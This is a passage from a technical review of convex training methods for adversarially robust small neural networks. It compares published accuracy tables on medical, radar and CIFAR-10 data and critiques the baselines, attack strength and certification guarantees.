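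The results also give little support to Bai and colleagues' claim that the gradient methods are highly sensitive to their starting weights. Under PGD attack, the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks had a standard deviation of 0.20 points across runs, compared with 0.49 for the robust program. Accuracy varied widely only with FGSM training, where the standard deviation was 4.77 points.

The objective also guarantees that at least 210 of the 600 training images are safe from every perturbation of size ε. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 390 images can have a misclassified input in their box. The exact number of safe images is probably higher than 210 and could be computed from the closed-form worst loss.

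### Mammographic masses

Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on the small medical data set from their timing comparison, where the task is to predict whether a breast mass is malignant. It has 581 training cases and about 249 test cases. They standardised each of the five features to a standard deviation of 1 and set ε = 0.12. The 120 patterns gave up to 240 neurons. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

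| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attacker | 81.14% | 57.83% | 52.75% | 0.414 |
| Gradient descent with PGD | 81.35% | 75.82% | 74.00% | 0.696 |
| Convex program, no attacker | 79.80% | 43.41% | 31.14% | 0.243 |
| Robust convex program | 80.00% | 75.72% | 75.68% | 0.966 |

The robust program and PGD training performed almost equally well. The robust program scored 1.7 points higher under PGD attack, a difference of about four test cases, and 1.4 points lower on unaltered data. Its clearer advantage was speed, as it took about a quarter as long as PGD training.

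The robust program's objective is 0.966, only slightly better than the value of 1 obtained by setting every weight to zero. The network can still be accurate because accuracy depends only on the sign of the score. A score of 0.03 with the right sign counts as correct but has a hinge loss of 0.97.

The robust constraints probably explain the high objective. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a neuron with a random direction and no bias would have its border too close to about 18% of the training points (roughly 100 of 581). The solver can adjust the direction within each pattern, but most of the sampled patterns probably still get zero weights. Adding the always-on pattern by hand, with a bias that the attacker cannot change, could lower the objective considerably.

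The PGD-trained network's true objective may be higher than 0.696, so these objectives do not strictly rank the two networks. With only five features, however, PGD probably comes close to the worst case. If so, the min-max optimum is around 0.7 or lower, and the convex upper bound is too high by at least a quarter.

The attack is somewhat artificial. The features are whole numbers, and some are codes for categories such as the shape of the mass. Moving a shape code by 0.12 standard deviations gives a value that no real patient has, so the test measures how smooth the classifier is more than how well it resists a realistic threat.

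### A small radius as protection against overfitting

On the same medical data, Bai and colleagues also trained with a much smaller radius, ε = 0.005, to see whether the robust program could improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. With 80 patterns and 15 runs, it reached 82.97%, compared with 79.44% for the convex program without an attacker, a difference of about nine test cases. They attribute the gain to the slope penalty in the worst-case loss.

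The benefit is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because the ordinary convex program overfits when solved to high precision. Bai and colleagues found that its less precise ADMM solutions were about 2 to 4 points more accurate on this data set, using the squared loss and no attacker. Gradient descent without an attacker reached 81.14% in the earlier test. The robust program probably improves on these simpler remedies by a point or two at most.

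Bai and colleagues found a similar result in a regression experiment. They fitted a one-feature function from eight training points and measured the squared error on 100 unaltered test points. The robust program had a lower average error than ordinary convex training at every radius from 0.1 to 0.9, with the lowest error near 0.3. At larger radii, the fitted function's constant stretches were too wide. Because the test inputs were unaltered, this result is also about overfitting, not resistance to attacks.

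### Quadratic networks on tabular data

Kuelbs and colleagues tested their exact convex program for quadratic activations on two small data sets, one of breast tumours and one, called Ionosphere, of radar signals labelled good or bad. They trained the network against perturbations in l2 balls but attacked it with perturbations in l-infinity balls, using only FGSM. The baseline was the same kind of network with standard training.

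| Breast cancer data: attack radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | 99.3% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary training | 99.3% | 86.4% | 67.9% | 44.3% | 27.9% | 15.0% |

| Ionosphere data: attack radius | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | 80.3% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 64.8% |
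| Ordinary training | 83.1% | 76.1% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% | 52.1% |

On the breast cancer data, robust training helped only against attacks larger than those it fully covered. The training ball had radius 1.5, and with nine features, the largest box that fits inside it has radius 0.5. The two networks were equally accurate against attacks of that size, but at 0.9 the robust network's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher.

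On the Ionosphere data, the training ball of radius 1.45 contains boxes of radius up to about 0.25, the size of the largest attack in the table. At that size, the robust network's accuracy is 64.8%, hardly better than the 64% or so from always predicting "good". The test sets were also small, with about 140 tumours and 71 signals judging by the reported accuracies, so each signal changes the Ionosphere accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

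FGSM does not always find the worst perturbation for a quadratic score, so both networks could do worse against a stronger attack. A second measurement, on the breast cancer data, gives better evidence because it does not rely on an attack. For quadratic networks, Kuelbs and colleagues can compute the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary. As the training radius rose from 0 to about 1.5, the average distance for correctly classified test points increased, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The robust program therefore moved the boundary away from typical test points, although some may still be very close to it.

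### Retraining the last two layers of an image classifier

For the larger classifier in their test of the penalty method, Kuelbs and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They kept the trained earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last two with a ReLU network in one version and a quadratic network in the other.

During training, Kuelbs and colleagues perturbed the features that the retained layers compute, within an l1 ball of radius 40 for the ReLU network and an l2 ball of radius 0.5 for the quadratic network. They trained both networks with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, then trained the ReLU network on the full set.

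The baseline was a ResNet-18 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The attacks changed the pixels by the amounts shown.

| Network | Training images for new layers | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quadratic layers | 1% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Robust ReLU layers | 1% | 93.5% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
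| Robust ReLU layers | all | 92.0% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 40.1% |
| Sharpness-aware training | not applicable | 92.8% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary training | not applicable | 94.0% | 58.8% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 17.0% |

With all the training images, the robust ReLU layers more than doubled accuracy at 8/255 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only two points. With 1% of the images, they gave no benefit over ordinary training, while the quadratic layers clearly did. Kuelbs and colleagues attribute this to the quadratic network's simplicity, which makes it less likely to overfit 500 images. The two kinds of layer also used different perturbation sets, so the activation function may not fully explain the difference.

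Sharpness-aware minimisation is too weak a baseline for claims about adversarial training. It is designed to improve accuracy on new, unaltered data, and it perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. The obvious comparison is a ResNet-18 trained with PGD. Without that comparison, the table does not support the claim that the convex method outperforms other adversarial training methods.

The attack also appears weak. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier usually loses almost all its accuracy to PGD at 8/255, but the one in the table kept 17%. FGSM, the attack that Kuelbs and colleagues name for their tabular data, could produce such a result. The retrained network's combination of 92.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.1% under attack is also suspiciously good. The adversarially trained teacher network of Melis and colleagues reached a similar 42% under AutoAttack but only 74% on unaltered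 images, even though its training could adjust every layer.

A guarantee for the last two layers would extend to pixels only with a limit on how far a small pixel change can move the features, and ordinary training does nothing to keep that limit small. The retained layers may amplify a tiny perturbation until the features leave the ball used in training. Testing the network with AutoAttack would show how much of the improvement is real.

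### What the guarantee means for new inputs

Bai and colleagues claim guaranteed robustness only on the training data, but a new input can have some protection if it lies close to a training point. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a new input differs from a training point by at most 0.03 in every feature. The box of radius 0.07 around the new input then lies inside the box of radius 0.1 around the training point. If the network is provably correct on the larger box, it gives the same answer throughout the smaller one.

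This helps very little with images. In the bird and ship experiment, a test image would have to be within 10 brightness levels of a training image in all 147 features, and most pairs of photographs differ by much more.

A new input can still be certified with little computation if no neuron switches on or off inside its perturbation box, because the scores are then linear in the box and the closed form for linear scores gives the exact worst-case margin. The accuracies under FGSM and PGD are measured without such proofs.

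Independent tests of the ReLU program would be valuable, preferably with well-tuned PGD training and exact verification. Kuelbs and colleagues changed the perturbation set and replaced the constraints with a penalty, so their experiments are not a replication of the original results. Yin and Lesage-Landry's 2026 experiments are also only indirect evidence, because they use a different robust objective.

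### Extending the method to deeper networks

Bai and colleagues propose building a deep network one layer at a time. A convex program trains a network with one hidden layer, the outputs of that layer become the inputs to the next program, and so on. They cite earlier work in which greedy training of this kind produced accurate deep networks without an attacker. Kuelbs and colleagues also suggest layer-by-layer robust training as future work.

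The robust version must track how perturbations pass through the layers already trained. The robust constraints make this easy for the first layer. Around a training point, a neuron that is on stays on, so its output changes by at most ε‖u_j‖₁, and a neuron that is off keeps outputting zero. These ranges form a new box with a different radius for each feature, which the next program can use in place of the original box.

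The new box is larger than the set of changes an attacker can cause, because it lets each neuron's output vary independently. Each added layer can loosen the bound further in this way, as in interval bound propagation. Each program would also be optimal only for the layers already fixed, so the finished network might not be globally optimal.

Another possibility is to train all the layers with a single convex program. Bai and colleagues point out that convex training programs already exist for deeper networks and for networks with several outputs, and they expect the same robust analysis to apply. The robust constraints would have to stop neurons from switching on or off in every hidden layer, which would exclude more networks than in the two-layer case. The program would also need activation patterns for each layer. As depth increases, the bound could therefore become looser and the program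 could take more computation to solve.
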